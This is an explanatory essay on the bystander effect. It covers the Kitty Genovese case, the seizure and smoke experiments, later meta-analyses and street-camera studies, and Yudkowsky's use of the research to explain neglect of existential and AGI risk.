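# The bystander effect and the neglect of existential risks

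## 1964 to 1970: the Genovese murder and the first experiments

People who warn of existential risks (risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential) are often asked, reasonably, why nobody is acting if the danger is real. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, the social psychologists Darley and Latané (1968) found that people who hear an emergency are slower and less likely to respond when they believe that others can hear it too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on risks from artificial intelligence who retold this line of research in *Bystander Apathy*, suggested that the finding partly explains why so few people act on risks to everyone.

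In the bystander effect, a person is less likely to help, or slower to help, when they think other potential helpers are present. The effect describes one person's behavior, but a victim cares whether anybody helps at all. The individual rate is the probability that a given bystander acts, and the group rate is the probability that at least one does. The individual rate can fall a long way while the group rate hardly moves, because a larger group also contains more people who might help. The newspaper story that set off the research was about the group rate, since it reported that none of 38 people helped.

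### The murder and the newspaper story

In the early hours of 13 March 1964, Winston Moseley attacked and killed Kitty Genovese, a 28-year-old bar manager, at her apartment building in Kew Gardens, Queens. New York had 636 murders that year, and the New York Times gave this one four paragraphs. Two weeks later it ran a front-page article by Martin Gansberg that made the case famous. According to Gansberg, 38 "respectable, law-abiding citizens" had watched for more than half an hour while the killer attacked three times, and only one witness called the police, after Genovese was dead. The Los Angeles Times' *The urban legend of Kitty Genovese and the 38 witnesses* (2020) reports that the number seems to have come from a conversation between the city's police commissioner and Abe Rosenthal, an editor at the New York Times. Rosenthal published a short book on the 38 witnesses in 1964. Preachers,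 professors and columnists blamed the neighbours' conduct on moral decay, alienation or the dehumanising city.

Much of the story was wrong. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, went back to the trial transcripts and drew on years of work by Joseph De May, a lawyer and local historian. There were two attacks, not three, and the first took place on the street. Three residents testified that they had seen Genovese and Moseley together there, but none reported seeing a stabbing. Irene Frost saw two people standing close together, not fighting, and went back to bed. Andre Picq saw a man bending over a woman on the ground and beating her. Robert Mozer saw the two kneeling by a bookshop and shouted, and Moseley ran off. Genovese then got up and walked unsteadily round the corner towards her entrance, where nobody at the witnesses'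 windows could see her. Moseley came back, found her in a stairwell at the rear and killed her. Carl Ross was the only known witness in a position to see the second attack.

Nobody has ever produced a list of the 38. Charles Skoller, the assistant district attorney at the time, recalled finding about half a dozen people who had seen what was going on and whom the prosecution could use. The Wilson Quarterly's *Kitty Genovese, Revised* gives a similar figure, perhaps as many as seven. More people heard something, and Skoller thought more than 38 could have heard screams.

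It is harder to establish who telephoned the police, and when. A former police officer, 15 years old in 1964, swore in an affidavit that his father had called the station after the first attack, and press reports from 1995 carried similar claims from other residents. Manning and colleagues do not treat these late recollections as proof. The end of the night is clearer. Ross telephoned a neighbour, Sophia Farrar, who ran to Genovese without knowing whether the attacker had gone, and held her until help came. Skoller says Farrar called the police herself before she went, while the Los Angeles Times reported that she shouted to a neighbour to do it. Genovese died on the way to hospital. In its 2016 obituary of Moseley, also published in The Bulletin as *His killing of Genovese shocked the nation* (2016), the New York Times conceded that its article had "grossly exaggerated" both the number of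 witnesses and what they had perceived. Rosenthal never conceded much, telling American Heritage in 2004, "There may have been 38; there may have been 39".

Even in the corrected account, some witnesses were at fault. Skoller kept two of them off the stand because he feared that their "horrible conduct" would distract the jury from Moseley's. Ross knew Genovese and recognised her, but he still delayed. The New Inquiry's *Don't Look Now* notes that he was drunk that night and was a closeted gay man, afraid of the police, in a state where homosexuality was illegal. Other neighbours were unsure what they had heard or assumed somebody else would call, according to an interview in WNYC Studios' *The Witnesses That Didn't*. In NPR's *What Really Happened The Night Kitty Genovese Was Murdered?* (2014), Kevin Cook, who wrote a book about the case, recounted that one wife told her husband thirty people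 must have called by now. That remark fits the later theory almost too well, but Ross would have been just as afraid of the police if he had been the only witness in the building.

Even if Gansberg's article had been right in every detail, it would not have shown a bystander effect, because nobody knows what any of the 38 would have done as the only witness. Rosenthal thought each of them had done what he or she might have done alone on any other night. Latané (2014), in *The “Myth” of Kitty Genovese*, recalled that he and his colleagues doubted this and designed their experiments to test it. The test compares how people respond to the same emergency alone and in company, so what happened in Kew Gardens does not affect its validity. Manning and colleagues, who did more than most to discredit the story within psychology, agree that the bystander effect does not depend on it. They argue that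 the story's portrayal of groups as dangerous made psychologists slow to study how groups can help.

### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané needed a believable emergency and a setting in which no subject could find out what the other bystanders were doing. They recruited 72 psychology students at New York University, 59 women and 13 men, for what was presented as a discussion of the personal problems of college life. Each student arrived alone, and an assistant led them to a small room with headphones and a microphone. The experimenter explained over the intercom that separate rooms would spare everyone embarrassment. He added that he would not be listening, which removed the one person who was obviously in charge. The participants would take turns speaking for about two minutes each, and a switch would keep all but the speaker's microphone off.

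All the other voices were tape recordings, so each session had only one real subject. The first speaker was a student who said he found it hard to adjust to New York and mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures when he studied hard. The other recorded participants described their own problems, and the real subject spoke last. When the student's turn came again, he began calmly, then grew louder and less coherent, asked for help, choked, said he was going to die and went quiet. Judges who listened to the tape thought he had clearly broken down by about 70 seconds into this speech. The tape cut out at 125 seconds. A subject who left the room would find the assistant at the end of the corridor, and the experimenters ended the session if the subject had not come out after six minutes.

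The experiment mainly varied the number of voices. Some subjects believed that they alone had heard the fit, some that one other person had heard it, and some that four others had. The main comparison used 52 of the women.

| Supposed bystanders, counting the subject | Women tested | Reported by the end of the fit | Average time to respond | Group rate by the end of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
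| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The third column shows the bystander effect. More time did not remove it. Every woman who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the fit, but only 62% of those who thought four others were listening ever did. No subject who had failed to report it within three minutes did so later.

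The last column comes from a formula that Darley and Latané put in a footnote. If each of *n* bystanders acts with probability *P*, and they decide independently, then the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *P*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*

With five bystanders, *P* is 0.31, so each fails to help with probability 0.69 and all five fail with probability 0.69^5, or about 0.16. The victim therefore gets help about 84% of the time. With two bystanders the figure is 1 − 0.38^2, or about 86%, and with one it is 85%. As the number of bystanders rose from one to five, the individual rate of helping fell by more than half, but the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the fit hardly changed.

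Victims with more bystanders waited longer for help. Forty-five seconds into the fit, a victim with one bystander had about an even chance of having received help, while a victim with five had no chance. The gap had closed by the end of the fit. Applying the same formula to the share of subjects who ever reported the fit gives a chance above 99% that at least one of five bystanders would report it.

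These group rates are less reliable than they look. They were calculated from individual responses, and no five people ever sat through the same fit. The sample was also small, so the 31% represents only four of 13 women. If three had reported instead, the group rate for five bystanders would have been about 73%, and if five had, about 91%. The safe reading is that the experiment gives no sign of a large fall in the group rate by the end of the fit. This differs greatly from the popular version, in which a victim with many witnesses is worse off than a victim with one. Later reviews and studies of street-camera footage examined the same distinction with far more data.

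Darley and Latané also looked for a type of person who does not help, but did not find one. Scales for authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, anomie (a sense of estrangement from society's norms), need for approval and social responsibility did not predict who would report or how fast. Of 16 personal measures, only the size of the community where a subject grew up correlated with speed, and the correlation was weak (r = −0.26). Subjects from larger communities were slower to report. Sixteen tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one such result by chance. Men were no faster than women. The sex of the other bystander made no detectable difference. Neither did hearing that he was a premedical student who worked in emergency wards, though only five women were tested with him.

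The students who stayed in their rooms seemed upset rather than indifferent, if anything more upset than those who had reported the emergency. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still deciding whether to help. They were torn between the shame of leaving a man to suffer and the fear of overreacting, wrecking the experiment or breaking the anonymity that the experimenter had stressed. A student who thought she was the only witness resolved this conflict quickly, because all the guilt of doing nothing would be hers.

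When several people witness an emergency, each feels less obliged to act because the others share the duty and would share the blame for inaction. This is called diffusion of responsibility. Darley and Latané added that somebody out of sight may already be helping, so a second helper would be useless or in the way.

The experiment supports diffusion of responsibility less directly than it supports the bystander effect itself. Subjects in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but had not been influenced by them, and the results contradict this. On a checklist of thoughts, 20 of 65 subjects ticked that the fit must be some sort of fake. They filled it in after learning that the fit was staged, which may have affected their memory. Darley and Latané judged from the subjects' nervousness and overheard exclamations ("My God, he's having a fit") that nearly everyone had believed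 in the fit at the time, and they excluded two subjects who had not. Diffusion of responsibility is still an inference from group size, but a good one, because the number of supposed listeners was almost the only thing that differed between the groups.

### The smoke-filled room

The two psychologists had deliberately separated the students with walls. In most emergencies people can see one another, and they studied that situation in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, also from 1968. Subjects filled in a questionnaire in a small room while smoke began to enter through a wall vent and the experimenters watched through a one-way mirror. In this experiment, any danger was to the bystanders themselves.

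Of the subjects who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. If three such people decided independently, someone should report it in 1 − 0.25^3, or about 98%, of groups. Latané and Darley ran eight groups of three real subjects, and somebody reported the smoke in three of them, or 38%. Eight groups are not many, but a true rate of 98% would almost never produce five failures in eight. In another version, one real subject sat with two confederates instructed to ignore the smoke, and only 10% of subjects reported it.

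The group rate fell steeply in the smoke-filled room but hardly moved in the seizure experiment. The difference is that students in the seizure experiment acted independently. They were in separate rooms and could not influence one another, so each additional student gave the victim another chance of getting help. In the smoke-filled room, three people who glanced at each other before deciding what was going on may have amounted to a single chance that someone would respond.

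Copying alone cannot account for the result, however. If three people always reached the same verdict, and reached it as a lone person would, groups would have reported the smoke 75% of the time, but they reported it only half that often. Being in a group must also have made people more likely to judge the smoke harmless. This happens because people hide their alarm in public, and each takes the others' calm as evidence of safety, an effect called pluralistic ignorance. Latané and Darley's interviews after the sessions fit this explanation well. Subjects who had not reported the smoke said that they had ruled out a fire. They had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. They did not describe waiting for somebody else to deal with a fire.

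The version with confederates shows how strongly calm faces can influence people, but it exaggerates what happens among strangers. The confederates would have stayed seated however much smoke came through the vent, while real bystanders may flinch. Darley, Teger and Lewis reported in 1973 that groups did not always inhibit a response, and Manning and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that bystanders who could communicate were protected against the effect. People are inhibited when they can see that others look calm but can't tell what they think.

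### Five steps to helping

Latané and Darley brought the experiments together in their 1970 book, *The Unresponsive Bystander*, and presented a model of what has to happen before anybody helps. According to Simply Psychology's *Bystander Effect In Psychology*, a bystander must notice that something is wrong, interpret it as an emergency, take personal responsibility, know what kind of help to give, and then act. A bystander who fails at any of these steps will not help, and other people can interfere with several of them.

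Other bystanders can keep a person from noticing an emergency. A college textbook from CNM suggests that the presence of others draws our attention away from our surroundings. The smoke experiment offers some support for this, since 63% of subjects who were alone noticed the smoke within five seconds, compared with 26% of those who were with others.

Pluralistic ignorance affects how bystanders interpret an event. Those who fail to help because of it are not shirking a duty, since as far as they can tell there is no emergency. Diffusion of responsibility acts at the next step, on people who already know that something is wrong. The seizure experiment bears mainly on this later step, because the subjects had heard the victim ask for help and could not see how anyone else was reacting.

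Fear of embarrassment mainly affects the last step, when a person who has decided to help must do so in front of others. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* calls this audience inhibition, and Latané calls it public cautiousness, "not wanting to stand out from a crowd". The fear also affects the earlier step of interpretation, because people hide their alarm in large part to avoid looking foolish.

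The three processes have little to do with the fourth step, knowing what to do. A bystander who is alone, certain of the danger and willing to deal with it can still fail at this step. In the seizure experiment, 18 of 65 subjects ticked "I didn't know what to do", although they only had to walk down a corridor and tell someone.

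## 1981 to 2025: what reviews and street cameras showed

### The 1981 review and its error

By 1981 psychologists had published more than 50 studies of group size and helping, which Latané and Steve Nida reviewed. In 48 of 56 comparisons, people helped more often alone than in groups, according to *Bystander Effect*, a chapter from FORRT, an open-science teaching project. About 75% of people helped when alone, and fewer than 53% did in groups.

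Latané and Nida also examined the group rate, and concluded that a victim is generally more likely to get help when there is a single witness. In *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, Stalder (2008) found a mistake in their figures for studies in which bystanders knew of one another but could not see or talk to one another, as in the seizure experiment. Latané and Nida had reported an average group rate of 89%, against 84% for lone bystanders, a gap small enough to be due to chance. They had apparently added up 24 results for lone bystanders and divided by 23. The correct figure for lone bystanders is 82%, which makes the gap statistically significant (p < 0.03), and Nida confirmed the correction. When bystanders are separated, a victim is slightly more likely to get help from a group than from one person.

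The correction did not touch the studies in which bystanders could see each other. There, groups were still less likely to help than lone bystanders. Stalder also sorted the results by group size:

| Chance that at least one bystander helps | 1 bystander | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated bystanders (calculated) | 80% | 87% | 91% | 84% | 93% |
| One subject with actors or other supposed bystanders, in contact (calculated) | 80% | 68% | 63% | 86% | 99% |
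| Real groups, in contact (observed) | 61% | 51% | 49% | no data | 58% |

Most of the figures for four or five bystanders come from a handful of results, and the 99% figure comes from one. The individual rate fell as groups grew in all three settings. The group rate rose with group size among separated bystanders (r = 0.34) and barely correlated with it in the other two settings. Stalder took these near-zero correlations as evidence against the idea that a victim is less safe with more witnesses.

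That inference is weaker than the correction. The correlations pool experiments with very different emergencies, while Latané and Nida compared each group with lone bystanders facing the same emergency. In the real groups, most of the drop comes with the second bystander, and a correlation across all sizes can easily miss it. But the size of the groups' disadvantage also depends on the method of averaging. In Latané and Nida's tables, the averages weighted by number of subjects show groups doing at least as well as lone bystanders. Latané and Nida acknowledged this but based their conclusion on the unweighted averages.

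The figures for separated bystanders have the same weakness as Darley and Latané's group rates, because both were calculated from data on individuals by assuming that people act independently. Two later studies avoided this assumption by using real groups, although they tested emailed requests for favours rather than emergencies. In their data, Stalder again found that larger groups gave the person asking a better chance of getting help.

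Latané and Nida thought that diffusion of responsibility was the only process inhibiting separated bystanders. If they were right, diffusion alone is usually too weak to cancel the advantage of having more potential helpers.

### The 2011 meta-analysis

Thirty years after that review, *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 independent effect sizes from research from the 1960s to 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. The overall effect in a fixed-effects model was *g* = −0.35.

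The statistic *g* puts different measures of helping, such as seconds to respond or the share who helped, on one scale. It is the difference between the average with others present and the average alone, divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for small samples. A value of −0.35 means people helped about a third of a standard deviation less when others were present. By a standard conversion, if 50% of people help when alone, about 35% would help with others present. The seizure experiment, the best-known demonstration of the effect, found a much stronger effect than is typical. The same conversion gives it a *g* of about −1.4 for five bystanders compared with one, and about −0.7 for two compared with one.

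A fixed-effects model usually assumes that every study measures the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. That is hard to believe here, because the experiments ranged from spilled pencils to staged violence, and Fischer and colleagues found that the effect varied with the situation. A random-effects model would have allowed the true effect to differ between studies. The −0.35 is best read as an average over the experiments that psychologists happened to run, with more weight on the precise studies, which are mostly the large ones. It is a poor guide to any particular emergency.

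The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous situations than in safe ones, and weaker when a perpetrator was present or helping risked physical harm. Fischer and colleagues explain this with the arousal-cost-reward model, in which people find it unpleasant to witness distress and act to relieve the feeling, after weighing the drawbacks and benefits of helping. People recognise a dangerous emergency as real more quickly and easily, so it causes more arousal and more helping. It also leaves less room for pluralistic ignorance, because bystanders are less likely to take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

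Other people can also be useful in a fight. The bystander effect was weaker when the bystanders were all men, and when they were not strangers. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were ordinary participants than when they were confederates told to stay passive or people present only virtually.

An earlier experiment by Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006), in *The unresponsive bystander*, shows the role of danger most clearly. As Jarrett (2005) described it in *The bystander phenomenon revisited*, 86 participants believed they were watching a live video feed of strangers meeting and flirting in the next room. In the third meeting, the man became aggressive and then violent towards the woman. He was large and powerful for some participants and skinny for others. Half the participants watched alone, and half sat with a confederate who shrugged and said that he or she did not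 want to get involved.

| Attacker | Helped when alone | Helped in company |
|---|---|---|
| Skinny man (low danger) | 50% | 6% |
| Large man (high danger) | 44% | 40% |

When the attacker was skinny, almost no one helped after the confederate shrugged, but when he was large, the shrug made almost no difference. People who were alone were no more willing to help against the large attacker, and if anything slightly less. The danger instead made people take less notice of the confederate. With perhaps 20 people in each condition, the 6% represents about one person, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

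### Conflicts on street cameras

Ethics committees will not let psychologists expose subjects to real violence, and laboratory groups seldom have more than a few members. Surveillance footage avoids both problems. In *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues used footage from the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, where camera operators had instructions to record every public conflict, from animated disagreements to grave violence. The researchers kept 219 of 1,225 clips. Each showed a conflict between at least two people, began before any police or paramedics arrived, and was clear enough to follow almost without a break.

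Four trained assistants coded the clips, treating the two people who began each conflict as its parties and everyone else as bystanders. A bystander counted as helping if they made calming gestures, touched someone soothingly, blocked the way between the parties, pulled or held an aggressor back, consoled a victim, or gave practical help to someone who was hurt.

At least one bystander helped in 90.9% of the conflicts. The rate did not differ detectably between the three cities, although people in central Cape Town feel considerably less safe than people in the other two. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would help by 1.10 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.18). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 90.9% is odds of about 10 to 1. One more bystander raises the odds to about 11 to 1, or 92%, and ten more raise them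 to about 26 to 1, or 96%.

On average, each conflict had 16.29 bystanders, and the coders counted 3.76 of them as intervening. That is roughly a quarter of the bystanders, yet almost every conflict drew help. If 16 people each had a 23% chance of acting and decided independently, at least one would act about 98% of the time. The observed rate is a little lower, which is unsurprising because some conflicts had far fewer witnesses and people on a street influence each other.

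None of this refutes the bystander effect, as Philpot and colleagues acknowledge. They measured whether anyone helped, and did not test whether each person would have been more likely to help alone. Suppose each bystander independently has a 50% chance of helping when there are two bystanders and a 20% chance when there are 16. The chance that at least one helps would then rise from 75% to 97%, even though each person is less likely to help. *Bystanders Form a Resource for Public Safety* (2025) contrasts the camera evidence with laboratory studies that suggested groups remain passive, but much of that contrast comes from comparing a group rate with an individual one.

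*Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention* (Liebst, Philpot and colleagues, 2019) used footage from Copenhagen to study 764 bystanders in 81 assaults reported to the police. Somebody intervened in 85% of the assaults, a figure that includes people who joined in the fighting. But each person was less likely to intervene when more people were there, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted for such dangerous situations. With about 26 more bystanders, the odds that a given person intervened were about 72% lower.

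Even this may reflect what Liebst and colleagues call helping saturation, rather than inhibition. They suggest that a street fight needs only about three peacemakers, so the thirteenth witness may stand back because others are already dealing with it. The experiments were designed to exclude saturation, since no subject could see anyone else helping, but it can't be excluded in street footage. Telling the two apart would require checking what others had already done when each person decided whether to help. The Copenhagen researchers proposed this but did not do it.

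A social tie to someone in the conflict mattered far more than the number of bystanders. The odds of intervening were about 20 times higher for people who had such a tie, and even the bottom of the confidence interval is a tenfold difference. The coders may have taken some people for friends because those people stepped in, although the coders had police files to check doubtful cases.

The most serious limit on the 90.9% figure is that Philpot and colleagues counted friends of the antagonists as bystanders. Help from friends is weak evidence of what strangers would do. Larger crowds may also contain more friends, which could partly explain why help was more likely in larger crowds. The data are correlational and cannot rule this out.

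The study also defined help broadly, counting even a single open-handed gesture. Including consolation did little to raise the figure, since it was the only form of help in just one of 85 randomly chosen clips. The footage had no sound, so the coders missed anyone who shouted at the attackers or said they were calling the police. Earlier estimates show how much the result depends on method. One study of case files found that bystanders mediated in 10.8% of assaults, another found that they intervened in 73.8%, and observers in bars reported calming interventions in 26% to 40%. Video is the better record, but these cameras covered nightlife and business districts, where many people had probably been drinking, so the 90.9% should not be applied to a quiet residential street at three in the morning.

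### Whether danger raises helping

The camera studies only partly support the claim that danger brings out helpers. In *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?*, Lindegaard, Liebst and colleagues (2022) analysed 80 filmed conflicts and found that intervention was 19 times more likely when danger was present than when it was absent. The severity of the danger made no detectable difference. According to their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they graded aggression second by second, from threatening gestures through punches and shoves to weapons or attacks on someone on the ground, and looked at when the first helper stepped in. Much of the 19-fold difference may be because there is little to intervene in before any aggression.

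In *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a narrative overview that covers the camera research, Levine (2025) reports this result as showing that intervention is unrelated to the level of danger. Levine, who co-wrote several of the studies, also writes that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, and cites the Copenhagen study without mentioning that individual bystanders intervened less when more people were present.

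Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that danger makes people more willing to help with the claim that it makes them less affected by the presence of others. Fischer's staged assault supports only the second claim, since people who were alone helped no more when the attacker was large. *The Positive Bystander Effect* (Fischer and Greitemeyer, 2013) reported that in a staged bicycle theft, a passive bystander even increased helping when people expected serious consequences for stepping in. Lindegaard and colleagues' 19-fold difference concerns willingness to help, and they found that the number of bystanders did not alter it. The Copenhagen result counts against a general reversal of the bystander effect in real violence, but it cannot show whether danger weakened the effect because there was no set of safer incidents for comparison.

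### Intervening and succeeding

Levine concludes from the camera research that getting people to intervene in serious emergencies is no longer the main problem, and that researchers should ask what makes intervention work. According to the Association for Psychological Science, an earlier study of 42 filmed incidents by Levine, Paul Taylor and Rachel Best found that attempts to calm a conflict succeeded more often when several people made them. In *Does Third-Party Intervention Matter?* (2023), Ejbye-Ernst found in footage from Amsterdam that physically forceful intervention stopped people fighting, while expressions of disapproval did not.

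Bystanders could hardly use force when the police officer Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck in Minneapolis on 25 May 2020. Levine, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, combined 12 publicly available videos and transcribed what everybody said. In just under 12 minutes, eight bystanders, strangers to Floyd and to one another, made 205 spoken interventions, 177 of them directed at the officers. Most often they said what they could see, that Floyd could not breathe or was not responding. They also asked questions and gave orders, and several filmed. When one man stepped off the pavement, an officer moved towards him and Chauvin drew his pepper spray. Bystanders stepped into the road seven more times, but nobody tried to pull Chauvin away.

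The bystanders noticed the emergency, understood it and took responsibility for it. Floyd still died, because the officers could have stopped but did not. Levine and colleagues identify five moments when one officer, Thomas Lane, raised a concern that matched something a bystander had just said. Four of these followed a statement about Floyd's condition or treatment. Lane's colleagues ignored or rejected each concern, and he did not press them. The researchers take these moments as evidence that the bystanders influenced Lane. The timing is consistent with this, but Lane was helping to restrain Floyd and could have reached the same concerns himself. A single case that ended in death is also not enough to establish which words might have worked. The case shows that a group rate of 100% can leave the victim no safer when the people who intervene lack the power to stop the harm.

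## 2006 to 2026: Yudkowsky's application to existential risk

The bystanders to George Floyd's murder knew they were watching an emergency. Yudkowsky applied the research to existential risk, where people disagree about whether there is an emergency.

### The 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky's chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, discusses errors that might distort how people think about extinction, ending with bystander apathy. He replies to people who ask why so few are acting if some existential risk is real. These people, he suggests, may themselves be behaving like the subjects in the smoke-filled room, checking on everyone else before they respond. If most people do this, pluralistic ignorance can keep all of them from acting, and he writes that anyone who asks the question before responding "may have just answered"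 it.

Yudkowsky calls the bystander effect "one possible component" of the explanation and lists many others. Nobody remembers a past extinction. People may be overconfident, or may prefer charities with a high chance of a modest success. Films have taught them that somebody saves the world in the end. Because extinction is so unpleasant to think about, they may also search harder for reasons why it won't happen than for reasons why it will. Most of these errors would affect a person even if nobody else were around, so the neglect of existential risks is not in itself evidence of a bystander effect.

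If the argument is right, the smoke experiment gives a rough idea of how much it matters. Suppose that nobody reports smoke when there is none. Of the subjects who sat alone in the smoke, 25% stayed silent, so silence from one independent witness is four times as likely without smoke as with it. Silence from three independent witnesses would be 64 times as likely (4 × 4 × 4), which is strong evidence that nothing is wrong. But five of the eight real groups of three stayed silent in the smoke, so silence from a real group is only 1.6 times as likely without smoke (1 ÷ 0.625). A group's calm is still some evidence that nothing is wrong, but much weaker than the group's size suggests.

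Yudkowsky gets one of the experiments wrong. He writes that larger numbers of people are less likely to act "not only individually, but also collectively". His example is a student with an apparent seizure, whom a single bystander helped 85% of the time and five bystanders helped 31% of the time. In Darley and Latané's experiment, 31% was the rate for each individual, and the calculated rate for the group was about 84%. The smoke-filled room experiment does support him, because the group rate there was low. The mistake matters for existential risk because many people in a large enough population will help even if each person is very unlikely to. If one person in a million acts, that is about 8,000 people worldwide.

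The chapter's next section warns against misusing this psychology. Almost any true but unwelcome idea will resemble some psychological error, so Yudkowsky tells readers to deal with the facts first, and asks why the psychology would matter if they find no factual mistakes. Estimating the chance of an asteroid strike, for example, requires studying astronomy and the historical record. He is mainly addressing people who dismiss predictions of disaster as a symptom of some psychological error, but the warning also applies to his own argument. It explains how people could ignore a real danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is real, because people who correctly see no danger behave the same way.

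### The 2009 posts

In *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky considers an evolutionary explanation. Early humans lived in bands of partial relatives, so saving a band member could be worth the risk if nobody else could do it. With three possible rescuers, whoever goes first takes the risk and the other two get the genetic benefit without it, which might have started an arms race over who could wait longest. He drops the idea because a gene for helping at once would spread through any group in which nobody helped. He adds that an arms race predicts long waits, while in the experiments people simply failed to help. His description of the experiments is only partly true, since subjects in the seizure experiment also took longer to respond when they thought more people were listening.

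Yudkowsky thinks it more likely that people evolved to handle emergencies among people they knew, and that a crowd of strangers is a modern problem. One of his readers cited an experiment in which 70% of pairs of friends helped, compared with 40% of pairs of strangers.

Yudkowsky also argues against the cynical view that people mainly want to avoid blame for not helping. He points out that subjects ignored smoke that could have endangered them, which a wish to avoid blame doesn't explain. He also says that telling people about the bystander effect reduces it, even though it doesn't make others more likely to hold them responsible. He calls this one of the main cases he can recall in which knowing about a bias seems to reduce it strongly.

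The evidence for that is thin. InThinking's *Beaman et al (1978)*, a page for psychology students, describes the best-known test. Beaman and colleagues divided 80 introductory psychology students into four groups of 20. One group watched a 50-minute film about why bystanders fail to help, another heard a lecture based on the film, a third heard a lecture on obesity and the last heard nothing. Two weeks later, the students came for a seemingly unrelated study. On the way, each walked with a female confederate into a room where a man lay on the floor, and the confederate ignored him. Of the students who had learned about helping, 42.5% helped him, compared with 25% of the others.

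That is about 17 of 40 students compared with 10 of 40, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. More than half of the students who had learned about the effect still did nothing. Because the confederate was present with every student, the experiment can't distinguish a weaker bystander effect from a general increase in willingness to help.

The closest later tests concern programmes that teach teenagers and students to step in against sexual assault. *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault* (Kettrey, Marx and Tanner‐Smith, 2019) reviewed 27 studies, 21 of them randomised. The programmes increased intervention over the next one to four months, but the effect was no longer statistically significant by six months. Many of them also teach people how to intervene, so the gains may owe little to knowing about the bystander effect.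 A bare reminder seems to do less. In *Be Responsible?*, a field experiment with 259 lone pedestrians, a researcher dropped eight pens nearby. When nobody else was around, 59% helped, compared with 42% when three confederates stood by doing nothing. A shirt with "Be Responsible" on the front made no significant difference. Teaching probably helps somewhat, for a while, but not "strongly".

Yudkowsky ends the post by wondering what happens in a crowd where everyone knows about the effect. None of these studies answers that question, and anyone who discusses existential risk with his readers is in such a crowd.

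In *Collective Apathy and the Internet*, published the next day, he argues that online groups are especially likely to fail to act. Their members are strangers who don't know how many others there are, can't exchange glances and don't depend on one another for anything else. Nobody's reputation suffers if they do nothing. He suggests that campaigns show a video of someone asking for help, publish the names and photographs of the first people who gave it, and offer bounties for small tasks whose completion anyone can verify.

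Readers replied that online groups often do act. They pointed to open-source software and to the campaign against Scientology by Anonymous, whose members hid their identities. One noted that successful campaigns tend to respond to a single outrage and take little time, unlike a campaign against world hunger. AI risk is more like world hunger in this respect. Yudkowsky's point about reputation has some experimental support, however. *How to reverse the Bystander Effect* (Jarrett, 2012) describes work by Marco van Bommel's team, who found that making people conscious of their public image could reverse the effect.

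### The fire alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky applied the smoke-filled room experiment directly to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He was answering people who thought AGI was too distant to prepare for, and who were in effect waiting for some later event to signal that everyone should start.

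Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. Yet people who would sit still in smoke leave when an alarm rings. He argues that an alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. People in a smoky room think they are hesitating because they aren't sure there is a fire, but he believes they are really worried about what the others think.

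He offers a way for readers to check this in themselves. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and finds this too uncertain to act on. They should imagine that everybody on Earth accepts the same 50% and agrees on what to do. If acting feels very different in that case, the uncertain date was not what held them back. The exercise is less revealing than he suggests, because universal agreement would also make a policy more likely to work and be some evidence that it was sensible. So even a person with no fear of embarrassment would find it easier to act.

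Yudkowsky expects no alarm for AGI because experts so often fail to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build a working aeroplane. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky selected these examples, so they can't show how often experts err in this direction, but he also cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave this an even chance within 44 years. Others answered a nearly identical question about every occupation, and the figure was 121 years. Yudkowsky distrusts his own forecasts too. In the 2008 chapter he recalled once giving AI a 90% chance of arriving between 2005 and 2025,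 a statement he had come to consider "complete gibberish".

Yudkowsky argues that if nobody can read the signs that AGI is coming, people will be able to dispute every sign short of AGI itself, and those who wait for one that everybody accepts will wait until it is too late.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, tentatively accepts that people hide their fear in company, but doubts that alarms stop them from doing so. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang as well, and people who sat with passive actors stayed where they were. A psychologist involved told her that the experiment was genuine but that his team never wrote it up. In 1979, ten people died in the restaurant of a burning Woolworths in Manchester. According to an evacuation expert, diners who had paid for their meals thought they had time to finish them, although they could see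 the smoke and hear the alarms. Grace suspects that when alarms do work, it is often because they wake people up or make an unbearable noise, or because somebody in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays.

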